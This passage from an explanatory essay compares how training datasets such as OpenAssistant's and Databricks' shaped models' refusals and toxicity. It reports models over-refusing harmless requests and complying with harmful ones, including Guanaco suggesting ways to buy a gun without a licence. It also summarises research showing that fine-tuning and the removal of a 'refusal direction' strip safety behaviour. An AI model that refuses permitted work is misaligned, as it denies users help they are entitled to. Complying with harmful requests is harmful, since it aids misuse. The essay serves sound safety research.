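Training on the Databricks records barely changed the larger model, which still produced toxic text almost four times out of five. Training on OpenAssistant's data cut the larger model's toxic output to about one reply in twenty. This is the best published evidence that models trained on OpenAssistant's data behaved as the guidelines intended, since LAION had volunteers label hate speech and moderators review it.

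But model size made a large and puzzling difference. The smaller model trained on OpenAssistant's data was still toxic 39% of the time, which is hardly a high degree of consistency. The larger OpenAssistant-trained model was less toxic than the smaller one, while the larger Dolly-trained model was more toxic than its smaller counterpart. Two sizes are too few to assume that OpenAssistant's own 30-billion-parameter LLaMA models would have scored 5% or lower.

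Wang and colleagues combined the OpenAssistant and Databricks data with two much larger collections of traditional language exercises, so OpenAssistant supplied only about 14% of the examples. At the larger model size, the resulting model was nearly as toxic as one trained on the Databricks data alone. A developer therefore cannot count on keeping the behaviour that came with one dataset after adding others. OpenAssistant's mixed Falcon model was trained on a higher share of the volunteers' data, combined with different datasets, so the toxicity result does not transfer directly to it.

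ShareGPT, in the last row, is a collection of chatbot conversations that users shared. Wang and colleagues say Vicuna's training data came from it. They suspect that the larger models trained on this kind of data learned a refusing style too well and turned down anything even moderately toxic. ChatGPT itself produced toxic text in 27.7% of cases, far more often than the models trained on chatbots' replies.

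Wang and colleagues did not make the same suggestion about OpenAssistant's data, and their score could not show whether it applied. A model asked for a hateful paragraph might decline, write something kind about the group instead, or go off topic, and all three would count as non-toxic. The 5.2% figure therefore shows that one model rarely wrote hateful text, but not that it refused.

### Refusing, warning or complying

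*TrustLLM* (2024) measured refusals directly in 16 models, including a 12-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model, using a trained classifier to sort replies into refusing and not refusing. Its misuse test used 344 harmful prompts from an existing collection and 261 written for the study.

They report that most open models did much worse than commercial ones on misuse and toxicity. This finding covers open models as a group, so it doesn't show how often the OpenAssistant model refused. Vidgen and colleagues found a similar pattern, with open models giving unsafe replies in 27% of cases and commercial models in 2%.

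The classifier has only two categories, so it doesn't distinguish an answer with a warning from plain compliance. It would put a careful explanation of a dangerous procedure that covers the risks in the same category as a cheerful one that doesn't mention them, although OpenAssistant's rankers had to penalise the second.

The project that supplied the 344 prompts and the classifier had a finer scheme. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023) introduced a collection of prompts that a responsible model should decline. As *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) describes it, the collection has 939 prompts, and the researchers sorted models' replies into six kinds:

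- the model says it cannot assist;
- it disputes an opinion in the request;
- it gives more than one perspective;
- it recognises the risk and answers cautiously with a disclaimer;
- it says it lacks the knowledge to answer accurately;
- it follows the instruction.

The fourth kind is close to what LAION asked volunteers to write on high-risk topics, and the scheme separates it from simply following the instruction. The researchers applied the scheme to GPT-4, ChatGPT, Claude, Llama 2, ChatGLM2 and Vicuna, but not to a Dolly or OpenAssistant model.

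The table shows how each test would label four replies to the same harmful request. Where a published description is unclear, the table gives the most likely label.

| Reply | Vidgen and colleagues | *TrustLLM* | *Do-Not-Answer* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | Not unsafe | Refusing | Cannot assist | Not toxic |
| Gives the method with a warning | Probably unsafe | Not refusing | Cautious answer with a disclaimer | Not toxic if polite |
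| Gives the method without a warning | Unsafe | Not refusing | Follows the instruction | Not toxic if polite |
| Rambles or misses the point | Not unsafe | Probably not refusing | No category of its own | Usually not toxic |

Only the *Do-Not-Answer* scheme has separate labels for the second and third replies. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators read enough of each reply to make this distinction, but their two labels do not record it.

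All these tests also focus on requests that a model should turn down. LAION's rule about warnings was mainly for requests that a model should answer, such as whether it is safe to take two common medicines together. Testing that rule would mean asking ordinary questions about medicine, law and chemistry, and recording whether each reply gave the information, stated the danger and advised the user to consult a professional. Bomb-making prompts cannot test it, because a good reply to them gives no instructions that would need a warning.

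Vidgen and colleagues also wrote their test prompts in English, while OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote in many languages, most often English and then Spanish. A model could answer the same request differently in Spanish, because different volunteers wrote and ranked the Spanish replies.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they complied with harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones. One model, Airavata, refused about 41% of harmless requests but complied with about 12% of harmful ones. The paper suggests that over-refusing models react to alarming words rather than to what the user wants.

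The counts of 60 and 69 unsafe replies therefore do not measure over-refusal. In principle, an OpenAssistant model could explain how to write a phishing email but refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer process, because the word resembles something in a request that a volunteer had refused.

*TrustLLM* tested for over-refusal with 200 prompts from XSTest, a set that checks whether models refuse safe requests because they sound dangerous. It found that many models were too cautious, and that the smallest Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, refused 57% of prompts that were not harmful. Vidgen and colleagues had found no unsafe replies from the 13-billion-parameter version, so Llama 2's good record on harmful requests may have come with frequent refusals of harmless ones. *TrustLLM* names Llama 2 and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, as examples of exaggerated caution. It does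 not name the OpenAssistant model, which is at most a weak hint that over-refusal was not that model's main problem.

Wang and colleagues noticed a milder form of the same behaviour in TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions. Larger models got more facts right, but they also hedged more and declined more often to give an informative answer. Training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on OpenAssistant's data raised its share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 23.6% to 48.6%, while training it on the Databricks records raised the share to 32.9%. So the OpenAssistant-trained model, which rarely wrote hateful text, did not avoid it simply by refusing to give useful answers.

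## Did the rules cause this behaviour, or did something else?

The clearest way to test the rules' effect would be to give two groups of writers the same prompts but different harmlessness rules, then fine-tune a separate copy of one base model on each group's responses. If the copies answered harmful requests differently, the rules would be the likely reason. OpenAI, OpenAssistant and Databricks did not report such an experiment.

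Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this, because they trained copies of the same LLaMA model separately on OpenAssistant's data and on the Databricks records. But the two datasets differ in much more than their rules. In a general test of chat quality, judged by another language model, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on OpenAssistant's data beat a reference model from OpenAI 58.1% of the time, while the one trained on the Databricks records beat it 13.7% of the time. A rule about harmful requests can't explain such a large gap on ordinary requests. Other differences, such as the length of the replies or the care people took over them, may explain it, and they could also have changed how the models responded to hateful prompts.

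That leaves indirect evidence on two separate links: whether the rules changed what people wrote, and whether what they wrote changed the models.

### How many refusals did people write?

Counting the refusals in each dataset would be a good start on the first link. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, collected 8,650 refusals from public training datasets and sorted them by reason. They found 27 in the Databricks records and 120 in Alpaca, the dataset behind the first Dolly. OpenAssistant's data was not among their sources, so the comparison still lacks a count for it.

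Even the count of 27 refusals is a minimum. Von Recum and colleagues began with a few refusals found by hand and with a language model. They then searched for records with mathematically similar text, checked the closest matches with a language model, and repeated the search a fixed number of times. The search could easily have missed refusals in unusual words. Their definition was also broad. It included replies that decline because the writer or model *cannot* do something, such as predicting the future, as well as those that decline because it *should not*. The number of Databricks employees' refusals on grounds of harm could therefore be higher or lower than 27.

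In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed 387 Databricks records that contained phrases suggesting a link to safety before using the rest in an experiment. Those records were 2.6% of the dataset, compared with 0.2% for the 27. Phrase matching also catches many records that are not refusals, such as an ordinary answer that mentions something illegal, so 387 is probably far higher than the number of refusals.

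Phrase matching also misses refusals that use no stock phrase. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared phrase matching with a safety classifier on 91,090 replies that models gave to harmful prompts, and the two methods disagreed on 9,653. In 8,917 of these cases, the classifier rated the reply safe although it contained no standard refusal phrase. One such reply advised the user to be kind to people online. The problem may be worse for replies that people wrote, because Databricks banned text from chatbots and OpenAssistant deleted messages with ChatGPT's typical wording, which should leave fewer of the phrases that automatic counts look for.

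Testing the effect of the rules would require counting the harmful requests as well as the refusals. Twenty-seven refusals would be 90% of the replies if employees wrote thirty harmful requests, but under 3% if they wrote a thousand. Researchers would then have to sort the replies to those requests into refusals on grounds of harm, admissions of ignorance, answers with a warning and plain compliance. For OpenAssistant, they would also need each reply's ranking by volunteers, because some models were trained only on the top-ranked replies.

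Several people would need to judge each record. When von Recum and colleagues had four annotators sort 501 refusals by reason, all four agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases, though the researchers had deliberately picked a varied set. They write that an unbiased picture would require many annotators to label a large random sample, and they considered this infeasible. A random sample would not help much with the Databricks records, because if about 27 of the 15,015 are refusals, a sample of 1,000 would contain about two. Reading the whole dataset would be tedious but possible, at least in English. OpenAssistant's multilingual dataset would take a much larger team.

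In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested Guanaco, a chatbot that another research group had fine-tuned on part of OpenAssistant's data. It gave unsafe replies to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 for a LLaMA model trained on Alpaca. Bianchi and colleagues concluded that OpenAssistant's data must include some safety examples. They also noticed that Guanaco often told users that something, such as buying a gun without a licence, might be illegal and then suggested ways to do it.

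That is an answer with a warning, which LAION asked for on high-risk topics such as law. This is the most specific resemblance between a published rule and the behaviour of a model trained on the resulting data, but it does not show that the rule caused the behaviour. Volunteers may have written such replies out of habit, or because they had seen ChatGPT do it. Guanaco also received a hidden instruction to be helpful, detailed and polite, which the Alpaca model did not, and the comparison covers only these two models on 50 prompts.

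### Why a few refusals can matter

If Databricks employees wrote only a few dozen refusals among 15,000 ordinary records, the effect of those refusals on the model would depend on how fine-tuning works.

Qi and colleagues write the quantity that fine-tuning tries to make small as a sum with one term for each example. Leaving out the system prompt, it is:

loss = −ln p(reply 1 | prompt 1) − ln p(reply 2 | prompt 2) − … − ln p(reply *m* | prompt *m*)

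Here p(reply | prompt) is the probability that the model gives to the written reply after seeing the prompt, and *m* is the number of examples. A reply that the model already considers certain adds nothing to the loss, and an unlikely one adds a lot. Because the loss is a plain sum, it can be split in two:

loss = (terms for ordinary examples) + (terms for refusals)

If three examples in a hundred are refusals, the refusals contribute three terms to the training loss and the other examples contribute 97. The influence of the two groups need not follow that ratio, because training pushes harder on the examples that the model gets wrong. For a single word, the push on the score of the correct word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word.

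As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model is trained on 97 ordinary examples and three refusals, and we look only at the first word of each reply. The model gives the correct first word a probability of 0.95 in each ordinary example, so each pushes with a strength of 0.05, or 4.85 in total. It gives the first word of each refusal a probability of only 0.01, so each refusal pushes with a strength of 0.99, or 2.97 in total. The refusals make up 3% of the examples but 38% of the push. They also push in roughly the same direction, toward beginning a reply by declining, and a reply that begins that way tends to continue as a refusal.

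The probabilities are also conditional on the prompt, but harmful and harmless prompts have a lot in common. "How do I make" can begin a question about bread or about a bomb, and the same parameters process both. If the prompts didn't overlap, the model would learn how to treat harmful ones from refusals alone. Because they do, ordinary examples also teach some general willingness to comply, and long replies influence the model more than short refusals because every word adds to the loss. We can't tell from the formula alone whether this willingness outweighs what the refusals teach.

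### How many refusals are enough?

Bianchi and colleagues tested this by varying the number of safety examples in the training data. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data as instructions and to produce safe responses, most of which were refusals. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples and fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on each mixture.

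Harmful replies began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. Scores on general tests barely changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 77.16 without the safety examples and 77.09 with 2,000. But with 2,000, it was overly cautious on more than half of 50 safe prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

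*LIMA* (2023) describes a model trained on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, 13 of them related to safety. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address, but was more likely to give an unsafe reply when the user only implied a bad purpose. We can't tell how much of its caution came from the 13 safety examples without a copy trained on only the other 987.

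The table puts these shares beside those for two of the earlier datasets:

| Training set | Safety-related examples | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, smallest addition | 100 of 20,100 | 0.5% | Harmful replies began to fall |
| Bianchi and colleagues, middle range | 500 to 1,000 | 2.4% to 4.8% | Harmful replies fell substantially |
| Bianchi and colleagues, largest addition | 2,000 of 22,000 | 9.1% | Over-refusal of more than half of the safe test prompts |
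| *LIMA* | 13 of 1,000 | 1.3% | Safe replies to 80% of sensitive prompts |
| InstructGPT demonstrations | About 115 of 12,725 | 0.9% | Ranking followed, so the effect of the demonstrations alone is unclear |
| Databricks records | At least 27 of 15,015 | 0.2% | Dolly 2.0 gave unsafe replies to 69 of 100 harmful prompts |

The rows count slightly different things. InstructGPT's 115 are sensitive prompts, many of which may have had ordinary answers, while the Databricks figure includes refusals unrelated to harm. Even so, the Databricks share is below the smallest that Bianchi and colleagues tried. Unless employees wrote many more refusals than von Recum and colleagues found, there were probably too few to make Dolly 2.0 refuse reliably. Databricks would have needed about 450 refusals to reach the 3% of the dataset that Bianchi and colleagues recommend.

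This is good evidence for the second link, that written refusals can change a model. It is weaker evidence about the three groups of human writers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals tend to sound alike, and a model may learn a uniform pattern faster than the varied refusals that hundreds of volunteers would write. So 500 refusals from OpenAssistant's volunteers might have had less effect on how a model responds to harmful requests, and perhaps also caused less over-refusal.

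The wording of the prompts mattered too. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others to refuse the equivalent instructions, such as writing a guide to breaking in. Models trained only on the questions complied more often with harmful instructions. A rule that produced many refusals of questions could therefore still leave a model that complies when the same request is phrased as a command.

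It is also unclear whether the number of refusals or their share of the training data matters. Bianchi and colleagues kept the ordinary examples at 20,000 as they added refusals, so both rose together. The difference is important for OpenAssistant's mixed Falcon model. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of its 29,899 OpenAssistant examples, or about 900, were refusals on grounds of harm. They would make up only 1% of the full mixture of roughly 88,400 examples. If the number matters, the model should still have learned to refuse, but if the share matters, the other datasets would have diluted the effect of the volunteers' refusals.

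### Refusals that came with the base model

A model can refuse a request even if it was never fine-tuned on refusals. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and counted replies that opened with common refusal phrases. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless instructions.

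This is less strange than it sounds because the researchers presented each instruction as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant, and a base model continues text plausibly. As one reader commented under the post, people often write about assistants who decline to do something criminal, and a base model would probably give a "henchman" fewer scruples.

One of the three was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which Meta trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT came out. It refused about half of the harmful instructions in short, blunt statements, whereas Vicuna, its chat version, gave long moral explanations. LLaMA also produced some confused replies, such as repeating the instruction.

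Dolly 2.0's base model, Pythia, refuses much less. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers reported that the 12-billion-parameter version refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. When he added Vicuna's opening text, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused all of them, though in many cases it claimed not to understand or to be unable to help. That short text changed the refusal rate far more than most differences between datasets do.

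Some of the 31 replies from Dolly 2.0 that Vidgen and colleagues did not consider unsafe may therefore have come from Pythia's existing tendencies, so a refusal by Dolly 2.0 does not prove that an employee wrote a refusal. Subtracting 13 from 31 would not give the effect of the employees' records, because the prompts, the opening text and the definition of a safe reply all differed.

The base model does not fully explain the behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured very different toxicity in copies of the same LLaMA model after training them on different datasets, so something in the data must have caused most of the difference.

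Kissane and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions, and took the average difference as a "refusal direction". Adding it made base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests. Removing it from two newer models, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, almost eliminated their refusals. The same direction worked in the base and chat versions of those two models, so chat training seems to have strengthened an ability they already had. For LLaMA, the match between versions was much poorer, and removing the direction from the base model did not work. Fine-tuning may therefore have had to teach the early LLaMA-based assistants more about refusing, which would make the writers' examples more important. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on one older model, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that the model's weaker abilities could also explain the result.

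### Text from ChatGPT

Newer base models may refuse partly because ChatGPT's replies have spread across the web and into their training text. This cannot explain Dolly 2.0, because its base model, Pythia, was trained on the Pile, which dates from 2020. The first LLaMA's web pages also predate ChatGPT. Commenters on the post by Kissane and colleagues raised two other possible causes for the newer models: Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data, and Qwen's developer has used text generated by its own models. A filter that removes dangerous answers but keeps refusals would leave refusals overrepresented among the responses to harmful requests in a base model's training text.

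The older models could instead have picked up refusals from ChatGPT through fine-tuning. Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on ShareGPT inherit some of ChatGPT's refusals. For example, Vicuna refuses to explain how to kill someone. Chatbot transcripts contain many refusals for a model to copy. About two thirds of the refusals that von Recum and colleagues collected came from two sets of chatbot conversations.

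OpenAssistant's mixed Falcon model may therefore have learned more about refusing from its Vicuna conversations than from the volunteers. Models trained only on OpenAssistant's data could also have learned to refuse from chatbot text, if volunteers pasted it in despite the ban. The project's filter could find only known phrases, so it would probably have missed a ChatGPT refusal with its first sentence cut. Volunteers, like Databricks employees, could also have picked up ChatGPT's style without copying its text.

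### What ordinary examples do to a model that already refuses

Qi and colleagues started with two models that already refused almost all harmful requests: Llama-2-7b-Chat, Meta's chat model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned these models on ordinary data, including Alpaca and the Databricks records without the 387 removed earlier, and measured how much of this refusal behaviour remained.

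They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the percentage that received a 5, before fine-tuning and after a single pass through the data:

| Model | Data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Databricks records | 0.6% | 12.1% |
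| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Databricks records | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |

The figures from before fine-tuning differ between datasets because each dataset came with its own standard system prompt. Fine-tuning on the Databricks records made Llama-2-7b-Chat give the most harmful kind of reply about 20 times as often, though seven out of eight replies were still less harmful than that.

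This result supports, but does not prove, the idea that Databricks employees could have made Dolly 2.0 easier to misuse by writing only harmless records. The lack of a harmlessness rule could therefore have mattered because it left the dataset without refusals. Qi and colleagues removed the records most likely to contain refusals, and did not report what happened with those records left in. They also started with models that refused harmful requests, whereas Databricks started with Pythia, which was much less cautious to begin with.

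Adding refusals helped less in Qi and colleagues' experiment than in Bianchi and colleagues'. Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples from the earlier study into the Alpaca data and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo again. The rate of the most harmful replies was 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Even the best result reversed less than half of the increase caused by fine-tuning on the Alpaca data alone. Qi and colleagues point out that OpenAI had used human feedback to make the original model safe, and that a few hundred demonstrations may not replace that.

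A test of refusals can also miss some of the damage. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) gave several chat models further training on the Databricks data, and all but Llama-2-7B became measurably more toxic. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, still refused most harmful requests after such training. But the replies it did give included a threat to kill someone for voting and a crude sexual insult, neither of which appeared before the training. Databricks' employees presumably wrote nothing like this, so the model must have learned it earlier.

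### Missing refusals, format or any further training?

Three explanations could fit these losses. The ordinary data might lack the refusals needed to keep the model refusing. Its format might teach compliance, for example because nearly every reply starts with an answer. Or refusal might be fragile enough that almost any further training disturbs it, whatever the examples contain.

Studies from 2026 lend most support to the last of these explanations. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma and LLaMA models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Safety fell substantially, though less than after training on harmful data. Since mathematics problems don't teach a model to help with harmful requests, the training probably reduced safety by disturbing what the models had learned before.

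Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that training on as few as 100 harmless examples could make models unsafe. Models that had given unsafe replies to almost no harmful requests gave them to as many as 85.7% after this kind of training, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. Earlier researchers had suspected that a few unusual examples caused most of the damage by pulling the model in the opposite direction to its safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by comparing examples that conflicted strongly with that training, examples that conflicted little, and examples chosen at random. All three caused comparable damage.

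The 85.7% figure is much higher than anything in the table above, even though Qi and colleagues used more than 14,000 Databricks records. It is a maximum across several models and settings, and Guo and colleagues counted every reply that their judge rated unsafe, not only those with the highest score. They also trained at least some of their models to refuse themselves, and those refusals may have been easier to remove than the ones Meta trained.

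Guo and colleagues then examined what had happened to the refusals inside the model. At each layer, they compared the strength of words that begin a refusal with that of words that begin an answer. In the original model, the refusal words were stronger by the end. After the harmless training, the refusal words still grew stronger through the layers, but the answer words rose earlier and higher. The measured change was concentrated near the output. In the last layer, one measure of how sensitive refusals were to small changes rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests and that training has overridden its refusal without erasing it.

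Two of their other findings fit that account. A few safety examples restored refusals, and starting the reply with a fixed refusal-like phrase halved the rate of unsafe replies without any training. So refusals in the data matter, even if their absence is not the whole cause. Further training weakens the habit of refusing, and including refusal examples in that training can protect or repair it. Qi and colleagues measured only a partial recovery, so the repair may not be complete for every model.

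There is less evidence on format. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several competing explanations for the damage. Safety training may affect little beyond the first words of a reply, or only a small part of the model. A model may drift back toward its original training, which involved far more text. Or the damage may depend on the new data's similarity to the safety data or on particular features of its content. Format could be involved in some of these, but Guo and colleagues found such broad damage that format is unlikely to be the main cause.

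The format of training replies does seem to affect over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested safety replies that explained a danger without explicitly refusing. The trained models refused more harmless requests when every one of these replies began with "Thank you for asking!" than when the same replies lacked that opening. The phrase itself doesn't suggest refusal, so the models had apparently learned to associate the fixed opening with declining. LAION gave its volunteers no guidance on phrasing refusals, which may have kept models trained on their work from learning a single formula.

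### Refusal data as a separate ingredient

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues knew of no open instruction dataset designed for safety, so they built their own. Anthropic had published red-teaming conversations and warned against training chatbots on them, but some developers did so anyway. Bianchi and colleagues found that one such model, MPT-7b-chat, refused many unsafe requests but often replied to others that it did not understand the question, a common reply in the Anthropic conversations.

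Qi and colleagues suggested that open-source training tools could mix in safety examples by default, so that a developer would have to choose to leave them out. People writing general demonstrations would then no longer be responsible for covering safety. A Databricks employee, for example, could write about campfires and comedy films without having to invent a harmful request.

In experiments, researchers now often train refusals with a separate set of examples. Guo and colleagues used a dedicated set for refusals and ordinary examples separately, and *Refuse without Refusal* compares different kinds of replies for safety training alone. These experiments do not show how many developers of released open models combine human-written demonstrations with a separate set of refusals. Developers who build on the older datasets have good reason to add refusals, because Von Recum and colleagues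 found few in the Databricks records and Hugging Face's No Robots has no category for them. Adding a few hundred would take little work, but the developer would also have to test the finished model on harmless requests, since Bianchi and colleagues' largest addition made theirs too cautious to be much use on questions that merely sounded dangerous.
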